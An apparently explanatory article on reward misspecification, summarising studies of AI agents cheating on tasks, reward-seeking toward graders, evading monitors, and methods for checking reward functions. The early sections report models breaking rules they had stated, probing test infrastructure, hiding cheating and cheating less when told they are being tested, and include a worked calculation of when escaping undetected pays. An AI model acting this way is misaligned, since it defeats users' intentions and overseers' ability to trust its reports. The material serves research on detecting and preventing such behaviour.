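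Language models have changed one part of Bensinger's argument. They learn what people mean from enormous amounts of text before developers train them with rewards, so a developer can write "do what the user intended" in plain English and the model will understand it. The rest of the argument remains, since a model may understand an intention and still not act on it, and researchers can now test whether it does.

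### Models that know the rule and break it

In June 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that recent models were cheating on some of its tasks. When METR asked one of these models about its cheating, the model answered that its users would not want this. This suggests that the model had not misunderstood the task.

*Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested the same thing on a larger scale by giving AI agents office-style work with documented rules. Persistent agents broke a documented rule in 1,016 runs. In 98.3% of these runs, the agent had been shown the rule's text before it first used a work tool. In 87 of the 98 violations examined more closely, the agent had written the rule in its own reasoning before breaking it. One agent noted that an exception procedure was meant for re-sending payments the bank had returned, then used it for something else.

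In 83% of the examined violations, these agents cited the user's goal as their reason for overriding the rule. They understood that people wanted both the work finished and the rule obeyed, but wrongly put finishing the work first.

Some cheating does come from misunderstanding. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked models about their attempts to cheat in its tests, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Often they admitted the action but said it was allowed, which the institute thinks may sometimes be sincere. A model's answer about its own conduct is therefore weak evidence of whether it knew it was doing something wrong, including in METR's study.

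In *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), clear instructions stopped most cheating but not all of it, which suggests that misunderstanding was not the whole explanation. The study tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges. Without a warning, they cheated in 33.0% of attempts, for instance by looking up published solutions. The strictest prompt listed the prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the rate to 8.5%, a drop that Hibbard and Loosemore might have expected. But eight models still passed challenges by cheating, and four cheated more under an anti-cheating prompt than without one. The remaining cheating also shifted from web searches to probing the test's own infrastructure.

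### Whose preferences does the model follow?

A model may break a rule it understands because its training has taught it to pursue whatever earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader (whatever scores its output) and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that follows the developers' intentions, so nobody can tell them apart by watching their behaviour.

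The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about their grader. They trained two copies of the same model on opposite sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, and the other described the reverse. They used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognise such a prompt as a test. They gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

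They applied this to checkpoints, saved copies of a model at different points in training, from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability without any safety training:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

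The late checkpoint followed the grader in both cases, even when the documents described its developers as preferring the opposite. Before reading any documents, it had broken the promise about 87% of the time, so its default behaviour matched that of a model that believes only results count. It often acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning.

The same trend appeared with preferences unrelated to ethics, such as which of two equivalent programming styles to use. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, the checkpoints increasingly followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little.

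Training for capability thus made this model more responsive to what it thought the grader would reward. It is less clear that the model also reasoned about the grader more often. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39% to 42%, so they did this in some transcripts without mentioning it. In one transcript, the user asked for an odd number, but a block of data showed that the grader rewarded even ones, and the model gave an even number.

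This is the strongest evidence against the idea that greater capability by itself leads a system to do what was meant. The late checkpoint was both more capable and more willing to act against its developers' stated wishes. However, these checkpoints come from a single run and had none of the safety training that a released model receives. vigji also did not find the effect in the open model Olmo 3.

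### When breaking a rule pays

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains why training could have this effect even on a system that fully understands its instructions. Baum considers an agent that earns reward for accomplishing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule earns more reward on average, even after penalties, training favours an agent that treats the rule as an obstacle to get around. Baum applies this analysis to the Hugging Face intrusion.

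Let R be the reward for success, F the penalty for a detected violation, and d the chance of detection. If the agent succeeds with probability p when it follows the rule and q when it breaks it, breaking the rule pays when

q·R − d·F > p·R

Suppose an agent has to solve security puzzles without leaving its test environment. A solution earns 10 points, and a detected escape costs 20. An agent that escapes and looks up the answers succeeds 90% of the time. One that stays inside solves 80% of the easy puzzles but only 30% of the hard ones. The average rewards are then:

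| Puzzle | Staying inside | Escaping, 20% detected | Escaping, 40% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Hard | 3 | 5 | 1 |

If 20% of escapes are detected, the best policy follows the rule on easy puzzles and breaks it on hard ones. A developer who tested the agent only on easy puzzles would conclude that it had learned to follow the rule. If 40% are detected, following the rule is best on both. But more training can make the agent less safe, because if it learns to hide its escapes well enough to bring detection below 30%, escaping from the hard puzzles becomes the best policy again.

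A higher penalty helps only up to a point. If the monitor catches 20% of escapes, any penalty above 30 makes escaping from a hard puzzle worse than staying inside. If it also wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, a penalty of F makes the average reward 3 − 0.05·F for staying inside and 9 − 0.2·F for escaping, so F has to exceed 40 to make escaping worse. Above 60, even honest attempts lose points on average, and an agent that could decline the puzzle for 0 points would do so.

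If an agent weighs the penalty for breaking a rule against the gain, a large enough gain can lead it to break the rule even when it is certain to be caught. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) calls this "outbidding" and counts it as a failure separate from evading the monitor. In the paper's example, an agent that is always caught loses 11 points on average by escaping from a hard puzzle worth 10. If the puzzle is worth 50, escaping earns an average of 25 points (45 minus a penalty of 20), while staying inside earns 15.

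Understanding the rule doesn't change any of these sums. It can even increase the expected reward from a violation, because an agent that knows what the monitor looks for can avoid detection. Baum argues that, even if nobody scores the agent's reasoning, reward can also favour *motivated reasoning*, in which the agent persuades itself that the rule doesn't apply. Rewarding an action also makes the reasoning that led to it more common.

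*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports such reasoning in models that were first trained to hold a set of rules and then rewarded for breaking them. The models still remembered the rules. When given a harmful request rewritten as mathematics, one reasoned that answering would not break its rule against serious harm because the user was only asking for an analysis. Some effect of the earlier training did survive, as these models cheated about half as often on a different set of tasks as a model without that training.

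Baum's analysis identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward, but training may never find that behaviour. The analysis also assumes that only rewards and penalties shape the agent, whereas developers train models in other ways too. It therefore predicts a pressure towards breaking rules, but researchers have to measure how strongly that pressure affects behaviour.

### Do low cheating rates show better goals?

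In recent tests, some models cheated far more often than others. Gray Swan, a security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It covers 20 models in 25 scenarios where an agent can cheat on an ordinary task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

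Cheating rates have also fallen quickly within one company. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested 44 model versions on programming tasks where they could pass a test by writing a special case into the code. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, cheated in 80.0% of 60 episodes. Claude Opus 5, released a month later, cheated in 1.7%, and the three Claude models released in September and October never did.

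The later models probably did not simply understand the tasks better. Claude Opus 4.8, from May, cheated in 70.0% of its episodes and disclosed the conflict with the test in 76.7%. These figures add up to more than 100%, so in at least 46.7% of episodes it recognized and reported the conflict but cheated anyway. Something else must have changed by July, and the obvious candidate is how Anthropic trained the models.

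These results count against any claim that capable models inevitably cheat. They also give Hibbard's position some support, since developers seem to have corrected the behaviour by further training. But the new models may care more about doing the task as intended, or they may have become better at recognising when someone is checking. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) shows how the second can happen. A penalty on detected cheating can replace open cheating with concealed cheating, while the number of flagged episodes falls.

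One of the best-behaved models shows some evidence of this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. When peralice added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour", the rate fell to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. On most of peralice's other tasks, Fable 5.2 seemed almost never to cheat, but on closer inspection, some of its solutions used different numbers from the ones it claimed to have used.

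peralice calls these results very tentative, since they took only a couple of days and the added line was tried on a single task. The line may also have worked in a more innocent way, because a model might take a mention of its behaviour as a hint that the shortcut is off limits. In that case, the model would be responding to what people want rather than to the risk of being caught.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them. This prevents a model from memorising the scenarios, but not from recognising that it is being tested. A low score alone is consistent with both explanations.

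To test whether a model avoids shortcuts because users don't want them or because it expects monitors to catch them, researchers would have to change its beliefs about the checks while leaving its instructions the same. They could adapt the method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3, giving two copies of a low-cheating model documents that agree on what users want. One copy's documents would describe monitors that catch a certain kind of shortcut, and the other's would describe monitors that never look for it. The researchers would then give both copies tasks where the shortcut helps and count violations with a check that the documents don't mention. If both copies cheat in about 1% of runs, the model's restraint doesn't depend on this kind of detection. If the copy that expects no check cheats in 30% of runs, the model's low cheating rate came largely from avoiding what it expected monitors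 to catch.

The researchers would also have to confirm that the documents had changed the model's beliefs, because two copies unaffected by the documents would behave alike whatever their goals. Højmark and colleagues tested o3's checkpoints and the open model gpt-oss-120b, which are much older than the models with the lowest cheating rates.

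## How can specification errors be found, and their damage limited?

Developers can look for specification errors before training, by examining the reward, or afterwards, by examining what the system learned. Neither method finds every error, so researchers have also designed systems that should do limited harm when the reward contains a mistake nobody noticed.

### Checking a reward before training

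Some checks need only arithmetic. For example, the designer can take two outcomes, one clearly worse than the other, and calculate which has the higher return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) included this among eight sanity checks in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They applied the checks to 19 publications on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning, ten of which they studied in detail, usually with help from those papers' authors. A reward that fails any of the first four checks below is faulty, while failing any of the last four is only a warning.

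| What to look for | What the driving papers contained |
|---|---|
| Rewards for a way of driving, not for its results | 13 of 19 papers; none of the 8 examined closely kept these apart from the true reward |
| A worse outcome with a higher return | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | None of 9 rewards demanded safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old |
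| Loopholes that training can find | One racing car always tried to stay in the middle of the track |
| Missing considerations | No count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Considerations counted twice | No count; a collision penalty and a repair bill can both cover the same dent |
| Tuning by trial and error | All 8 teams that described how they worked |
| An incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

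One of the faulty rewards came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. At each step the car earned

r = Δd + 0.05·Δv − 0.00002·Δc − 2·Δs − 2·Δo

where each Δ is a change since the last step. Here d is the distance covered in metres, v the speed in km/h, c the collision damage from 0 to 1, and s and o the shares of the car on the pavement and in the opposite lane. Suppose the route is 1 km long and the car reaches 60 km/h. A successful drive earns 1,000 + 3 = 1,003. A drive that ends halfway in a head-on crash earns 500 + 3 − 0.00002 − 2, or about 501. A car that stays parked earns 0, so the best policy would rather crash than stay at home. The penalty for wrecking the car is as large as the reward for driving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

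Raising the penalty for a crash to 1,000 lowers the return of the failed drive to −499, which puts the three outcomes in the right order. But the reward still favours driving over parking at far too high a crash rate. If C is the penalty, driving and parking have equal average returns when the car completes (C − 501)/1,003 successful drives for every crash. With C at 1,000, that is one success for every two crashes, or about one crash per kilometre. The strictest of the nine published rewards had about the same break-even crash rate, which Knox and colleagues estimate is 2,000 times that of drunk teenagers. Lowering the break-even rate to even that of drunk teenagers would require a crash penalty of about 2 million in the CARLA reward.

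Designers have a reason to keep the crash penalty small. An agent that is just starting to learn crashes often, and a large penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value, so that the smaller penalty is a temporary aid to learning and not part of the goal.

This arithmetic covers only the outcomes someone thinks to compare. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also concerns self-driving cars, found no other comprehensive framework for validating rewards and called it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages bad driving. A program can help by choosing which situations to examine. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), one useful situation was a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, where the reward led the self-driving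 car to crash. A search for difficult-looking traffic would have missed it. These experiments used a simulated designer, so they show that the program finds informative situations but not how well people would use them.

### How far apart are two rewards?

If people already have a reward function they trust, they can measure how far a new one is from it. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because the size of the difference doesn't show whether the two rank policies the same way. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not how policies rank, while a reward function with tiny values is numerically close to its negative, which ranks policies in the opposite order.

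Training an agent on the new reward and watching what it does is also an unreliable test. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who likes outcome A best, then B, then C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

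Their measure, called EPIC, ignores differences that leave the best policies unchanged in every environment. These are the scale of the reward, a constant added to every step, and potential-based shaping. It first removes the shaping. For a step from state s to state s′ by action a, the corrected reward is

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + average of [γ·R(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γ·R(S, A, S′)]

where S and S′ are random states and A is a random action. If a designer has added a shaping reward of γ·φ(s′) − φ(s), the average contributes −γ·φ(s′) + φ(s), and the two cancel. EPIC then takes the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over some collection of steps:

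distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. In the earlier table of 1,000 actions, the average error is only 0.2, but the correlation between the true and listed values is about −0.09, so the distance is 0.74. EPIC therefore detects an error that barely shows in the average. But if the comparison leaves out the one bad action, the distance is 0.

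Gleave and colleagues demonstrated this weakness with a reward they called Mirage. An agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage was correct except near one spot beyond the wall, well off the best route, where it gave a higher reward than at the goal. Agents trained on it performed very badly. But when the researchers compared the rewards on an expert's movements, Mirage's distance from the true reward was only 0.00005, far less than that of two learned rewards that trained good agents. On random movements its distance was 0.017, still less than that of either learned reward. Only a mixture of expert and random movements reached the spot often enough to reveal the error, with a distance of 0.397.

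EPIC ignores an added constant because its theory assumes tasks that never end. In a task that can end early, a constant can decide whether a walking robot falls over on purpose, and EPIC misses this unless the comparison includes the state after the ending. The guarantee that comes with a small distance is also loose. The regret is at most

16·K·‖R‖·D / (1 − γ)

where D is the distance, ‖R‖ the size of the true reward, and K, which is at least 1, grows when the comparison covers the best policies' steps poorly. With γ at 0.99, the constants alone multiply the distance by 1,600.

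Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of measures with a tighter guarantee. STARC measures also ignore how a reward is divided among the possible results of an action, as long as the average is the same. If a jump lands well half the time, paying 2 for a good landing and 0 for a bad one is equivalent to paying 1 for both. The distance is then 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Let J₁ and J₂ be the returns under the two rewards. If J₂ ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

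J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (highest J₁ − lowest J₁) · distance

for some constant U. A matching lower bound means that a large distance always implies a possible loss. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC measure had a correlation of 0.856 with actual regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

The drawback is that the measure now depends on how the environment works. If the jump starts landing badly nine times out of ten, the two ways of rewarding it are no longer equivalent. Estimates can also be far off in larger tasks. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimate for the reversed reward was 1.71, so the method still ranked the candidates correctly.

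All of these measures compare a reward with a trusted one, which rarely exists outside benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned rewards with each other and trusting the largest group that agrees. That works only if the rewards in the group don't share a mistake, and rewards learned from the same raters may well share one.

### Checking what the system learned

After training, developers need a measure of success that wasn't part of the reward, such as whether the boat finished its race. They should also report the return. Knox and colleagues closely examined eight driving papers with shaped rewards, and only three reported it. Without the return, a reader who sees frequent crashes can't tell whether the agent failed to learn or learned to maximize a reward that penalizes crashes too lightly. A high return with little success suggests that the reward is at fault,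 but if both are low, the problem may be in the training.

The grid with the pits is small enough that comparing the agent with the best possible policy settles the question. Jueng computed that policy by *value iteration*. The program starts with an estimate for every square. It then repeatedly replaces each estimate with the highest total available from any move, adding the move's reward to the discounted estimate for the next square, until the estimates stop changing.

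For larger systems, Knox and colleagues describe a check that needs only two examples. The developer takes a record of the bad behaviour, changes it just enough to remove the fault, and computes the return of both versions. If the bad version has the higher return, the reward encourages the bad behaviour. On the grid, this check gives the same diagnosis as computing the best policy. With the pit at +5, walking into it returns 4.0 and walking to the goal returns 6.38, so the reward doesn't encourage walking into the pit. Raising the pit to +20 increases its return to 16.86, while the goal's stays at 6.38, so the reward now encourages the fault. OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it audited its goblin problem by scoring responses with and without creature words. The check works only after someone has noticed the bad behaviour and can write down a better alternative.

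*Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to choose which outputs to examine, based on where the reward model and the original language model disagree. The researchers sample several answers to a prompt, put the reward and the logarithm of each answer's probability on the same scale, and take the difference. People then judge the answers with the largest differences, and developers use these judgments to correct the reward model. In one example, the reward model gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic chemicals because its training data did not cover environmental harm, while the original model had given that answer a low probability. The researchers report better alignment on two tasks, even with a biased reward model. The method assumes that an answer is safe if the two models agree on it, so people would never judge a flattering answer that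 the original model readily writes and the reward model scores highly.

Many tools claim to explain why an agent acts as it does, and a natural test is whether they help anyone repair it. Rachum and colleagues propose a benchmark for this, the one that includes the Treasure Grid described earlier. They would put a known bug into an agent's training code or environment, then give the agent and one explanation tool to an AI programmer, which could experiment, retrain the agent and submit a fix. The score is

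(performance after repair − performance when broken) / (performance without the bug − performance when broken)

limited to between 0 and 1. If the broken agent scores 20, the healthy one 100 and the repaired one 80, the repair score is 0.75. The tool gets credit only for the improvement over an AI programmer working without it. Another AI programmer receives a plain description of the bug, which shows how much of the difficulty lies in finding the fault and how much in fixing it.

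The benchmark has no results yet. Its designers predict that some tools will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. Earlier evidence is mixed. In a 2021 experiment they cite, an agent playing Space Invaders couldn't see its own ship, and explanations based on altered game images raised the share of non-experts who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%. But in a 2026 benchmark for auditing language models, tools that did well in isolation often failed to help an AI investigator. The proposed benchmark also contains only bugs that researchers thought of, so a tool could do well on it and still miss bugs that nobody anticipated.

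### Rewards tuned to one learner

Designers usually find a reward's faults by training an agent, watching it, adjusting the reward and trying again. This process catches gross errors, and Knox and colleagues suspect it is why they found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers. But it tests the reward with only one learning algorithm, one set of settings and one length of training, and the final run is often longer than the trial runs.

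On the grid with the pit at +5, a designer who tests only an agent that explores thoroughly sees no problem, but another team that reuses the reward with a less thorough learner gets an agent that jumps into the pit. Conversely, a truly bad reward can look harmless as long as the learner is too weak to exploit it.

Booth, Knox and colleagues studied this practice in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). Their computer experiments confirmed that a reward can be overfitted to an algorithm and its settings, and they saw signs of this when they watched experts design rewards. The experts also tended to judge how good each situation or action was by itself, although an agent can collect a small reward many times.

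Knox and colleagues do accept tuning a shaping reward if the designers keep it separate from the true reward, since shaping is an aid to learning. They also accept tuning when watching an agent changes the designers' view of what the task should be. In either case, a designer can test the finished reward with a learner that wasn't used in the tuning.

### Scores that rise under random rewards

A benchmark score can also improve when the reward contains no information about which answers are correct, as Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Almost three-quarters of the improvement therefore didn't depend on whether the rewards were correct. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*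 (2026) adds that the Qwen models improved with rewards for format alone, and even with rewards for wrong answers.

This is surprising because random rewards don't covary with any trait of the answers, so on average they shouldn't move the model in any direction. One explanation is *clipping*, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. The upper limit never affects a token that already has a probability of 0.9, since 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1, but the lower limit can. Random increases and decreases therefore don't quite cancel, and the model drifts towards what it already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes reasoning in computer code, which helps it solve these problems.

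Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On a benchmark without this contamination, only correct rewards gave stable improvements. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that the training makes the model retrieve stored answers. Other researchers doubt both accounts. They argue that the bias from clipping is too small to matter, and they found improvements in models outside the Qwen family, which they attribute to the strength of the starting model.

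The prompt matters as well. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that one of the experiments left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and that Qwen-Math is very sensitive to such details. A model with a low starting score can improve just by settling on a better format. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers gave random rewards to versions of OLMo-2 as they answered strings of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the string came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Two versions of the model also changed by different amounts when trained on identical responses and rewards.

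The effect has limits. Llama and an OLMo model improved little or got worse in the comparison that Gupta and Joshi describe, and the improvements largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. But a developer who tested a faulty reward by training Qwen2.5-Math and scoring it on an old benchmark would have seen the score rise, and might have concluded that the reward worked. Training a second copy with random rewards shows how much of the rise would have happened anyway. Repeating the test with other model families and with problems newer than the model makes it stronger.

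### Treating the written reward as evidence

Some errors will get past every check, so a system might do better not to take its reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and assumes the designer chose it with particular training situations in mind.

In one example, a robot must reach a target over dirt and grass. The designer prefers that it travel on dirt and sets the rewards accordingly, but doesn't consider lava because the training maps have none. Lava therefore gets a weight of 0, and on a new map with lava, an ordinary agent walks straight through it.

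Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and w the true ones. The robot computes

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · e^(β·w·f(w̃)) / Z(w)

f(w̃) is how much dirt, grass and lava an agent with the written weights crosses in training, and β is how carefully the designer chose those weights. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written. A set of true weights is thus more probable if, judged by those weights, the written reward produces good training behaviour compared with the other possible rewards. The robot learns a good deal about grass because the training maps contain it. The lava weight changes neither the exponential nor Z(w), since the maps contain no lava, so the robot remains as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

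To stay out of the lava, the robot must be averse to risk as well as uncertain about the lava's value. Suppose each square of dirt scores −1, and lava is equally likely to score −10, 0 or +10. A shortcut crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, while a detour crosses six squares of dirt. The shortcut averages −3 and the detour −6, so a robot that maximizes its average score takes the shortcut. A robot that compares the worst cases, −13 for the shortcut and −6 for the detour, takes the detour.

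This caution also makes the robot avoid harmless unfamiliar things, such as a new footbridge. Z(w) takes a lot of computation because it requires knowing how an agent would behave under many other rewards, so the researchers approximate it. The method assumes that the written reward works well in training. If it doesn't, as with the boat that circled the lagoon or the reversed sign in GPT-2's training, the robot takes the bad behaviour as evidence of what the designer wanted. The robot must also be able to tell that lava is new, because it has no reason to be uncertain if its camera can't distinguish lava from dirt.

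### Choosing at random from the better options

A *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits how hard a system searches for high-reward actions. It starts with a base distribution, such as the actions people ordinarily take in the same situation, and ranks these actions by the proxy reward. It then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping the actions' relative frequencies.

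The guarantee takes one line to prove. If people take an action with probability P(a), the quantilizer takes it with probability at most P(a)/q. For any harm c(a) that is never negative,

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · expected harm of the base distribution

The designers don't have to know which actions are harmful. They only have to believe that ordinary behaviour rarely is. In the table of 1,000 actions, with each action equally common in the base distribution, the results are:

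| Fraction q | Chance of taking the bad action | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (a random action) | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 7.3 |
| 10% | 1% | 8.4 |
| 1% | 10% | −1.0 |
| 0.1% (a full search) | 100% | −100 |

This is a stricter limit than a KL penalty, which depends on the average change and so lets some very rare responses become vastly more common. With q at 10%, no response becomes more than ten times as common as it was.

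However, a quantilizer can't do much better than the best of ordinary behaviour. It would almost never find a move that people would play once in a billion games. The designers must also choose q without knowing the size of the error, and in the table, changing q from 10% to 1% turns a good result into a bad one. The bound weakens quickly when a system acts many times. If it picks from the top 10% at each of 20 steps, a particular sequence of actions can become 10^20 times as likely as it is under ordinary behaviour. Applying the method to whole plans avoids this, but requires a base distribution over plans. The method also doesn't help if ordinary behaviour is already harmful, since the bound allows that harm to grow by a factor of 1/q.

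### Penalizing known exploits

*Constrained learning* keeps the imperfect reward but limits or penalises certain behaviour. Side-effect penalties apply this idea to changes to the environment in general. Osei applied it to two particular exploits in the cleaning grid, where an agent could get a clean reading from its dirt sensor by hiding dirt under a rug. The agent lost 2 points each time it covered dirt, and another 2 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended.

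By the end of an episode, any dirt that has disappeared from the sensor is in the bin, under a rug or in the agent's hands. It follows that

sensor gain = dirt delivered + number of penalized events

so the penalized events measure the gap between the sensor and the real goal exactly. If a program stopped the agent after K such events, the dirt delivered could never fall more than K short of the sensor gain. Osei proved this but tested only the version with a fixed penalty.

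The penalized agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt, while the original agent had delivered none. Both scored 23 on the sensor. The penalty may not explain all of this improvement, because the penalized agent also trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of genuine cleaning. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote these demonstrations, and the agent's real performance fell back towards the original agent's.

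The method assumes that the designers already know the exploits. Osei chose the penalties after seeing how the agent cheated, and the exact accounting works only because just three things can happen to the dirt. An agent that learned to block the sensor would avoid the penalty. The test also used only one layout.

### Discounting rewards that raters disagree about

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, doesn't require a list of exploits. Several networks estimate the value of each action, several raters judge its reward, and the agent trusts an action less when either group disagrees. Its score is

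μ / (1 + λ·(α·σ_m + β·σ_h))

where μ is the average estimate, σ_m the spread among the networks and σ_h the spread among the raters. The remaining letters set how cautious the agent is. Suppose λ is 2 and α and β are both 0.5. A trap with an estimate of 8 and spreads of 2 and 4 scores 8/7, or 1.1. A goal with an estimate of 6 and spreads of 0.5 scores 6/2, or 3, so the agent chooses the goal.

On a grid with three traps that paid a misleading reward, visits to the traps fell 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. The agent's reward fell from 166 to 1.2, but much of that loss is intended, since the traps supplied the reward. In a smaller test, the true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0, so the agent avoided most of the damage but still didn't do well. Singha reports a final gap of 3.2 between the observed and true returns, but by the paper's own definition and figures it should be 13.1 (9.1 minus −4.0).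 The ordinary agent's gap was 77.6.

Measuring disagreement without acting on it reduced trap visits only from 16.2 to 13.5 per episode. Visits came close to zero only when the agent also discounted its estimates.

These results depend on raters disagreeing where the reward is wrong, and Singha simulated raters who did. One gave steady, accurate ratings, one found the traps mildly attractive and one rated them erratically. Real raters can make the same mistake. Those who preferred copied summaries, or the users who rewarded GPT-4o's flattery, may have agreed quite well, and the method would then have relied on the faulty reward. The formula also fails when estimates are negative, because dividing a negative estimate by a number above 1 raises it. An uncertain action with an estimate of −10 and a divisor of 5 scores −2, which beats an action certain to be worth −3.
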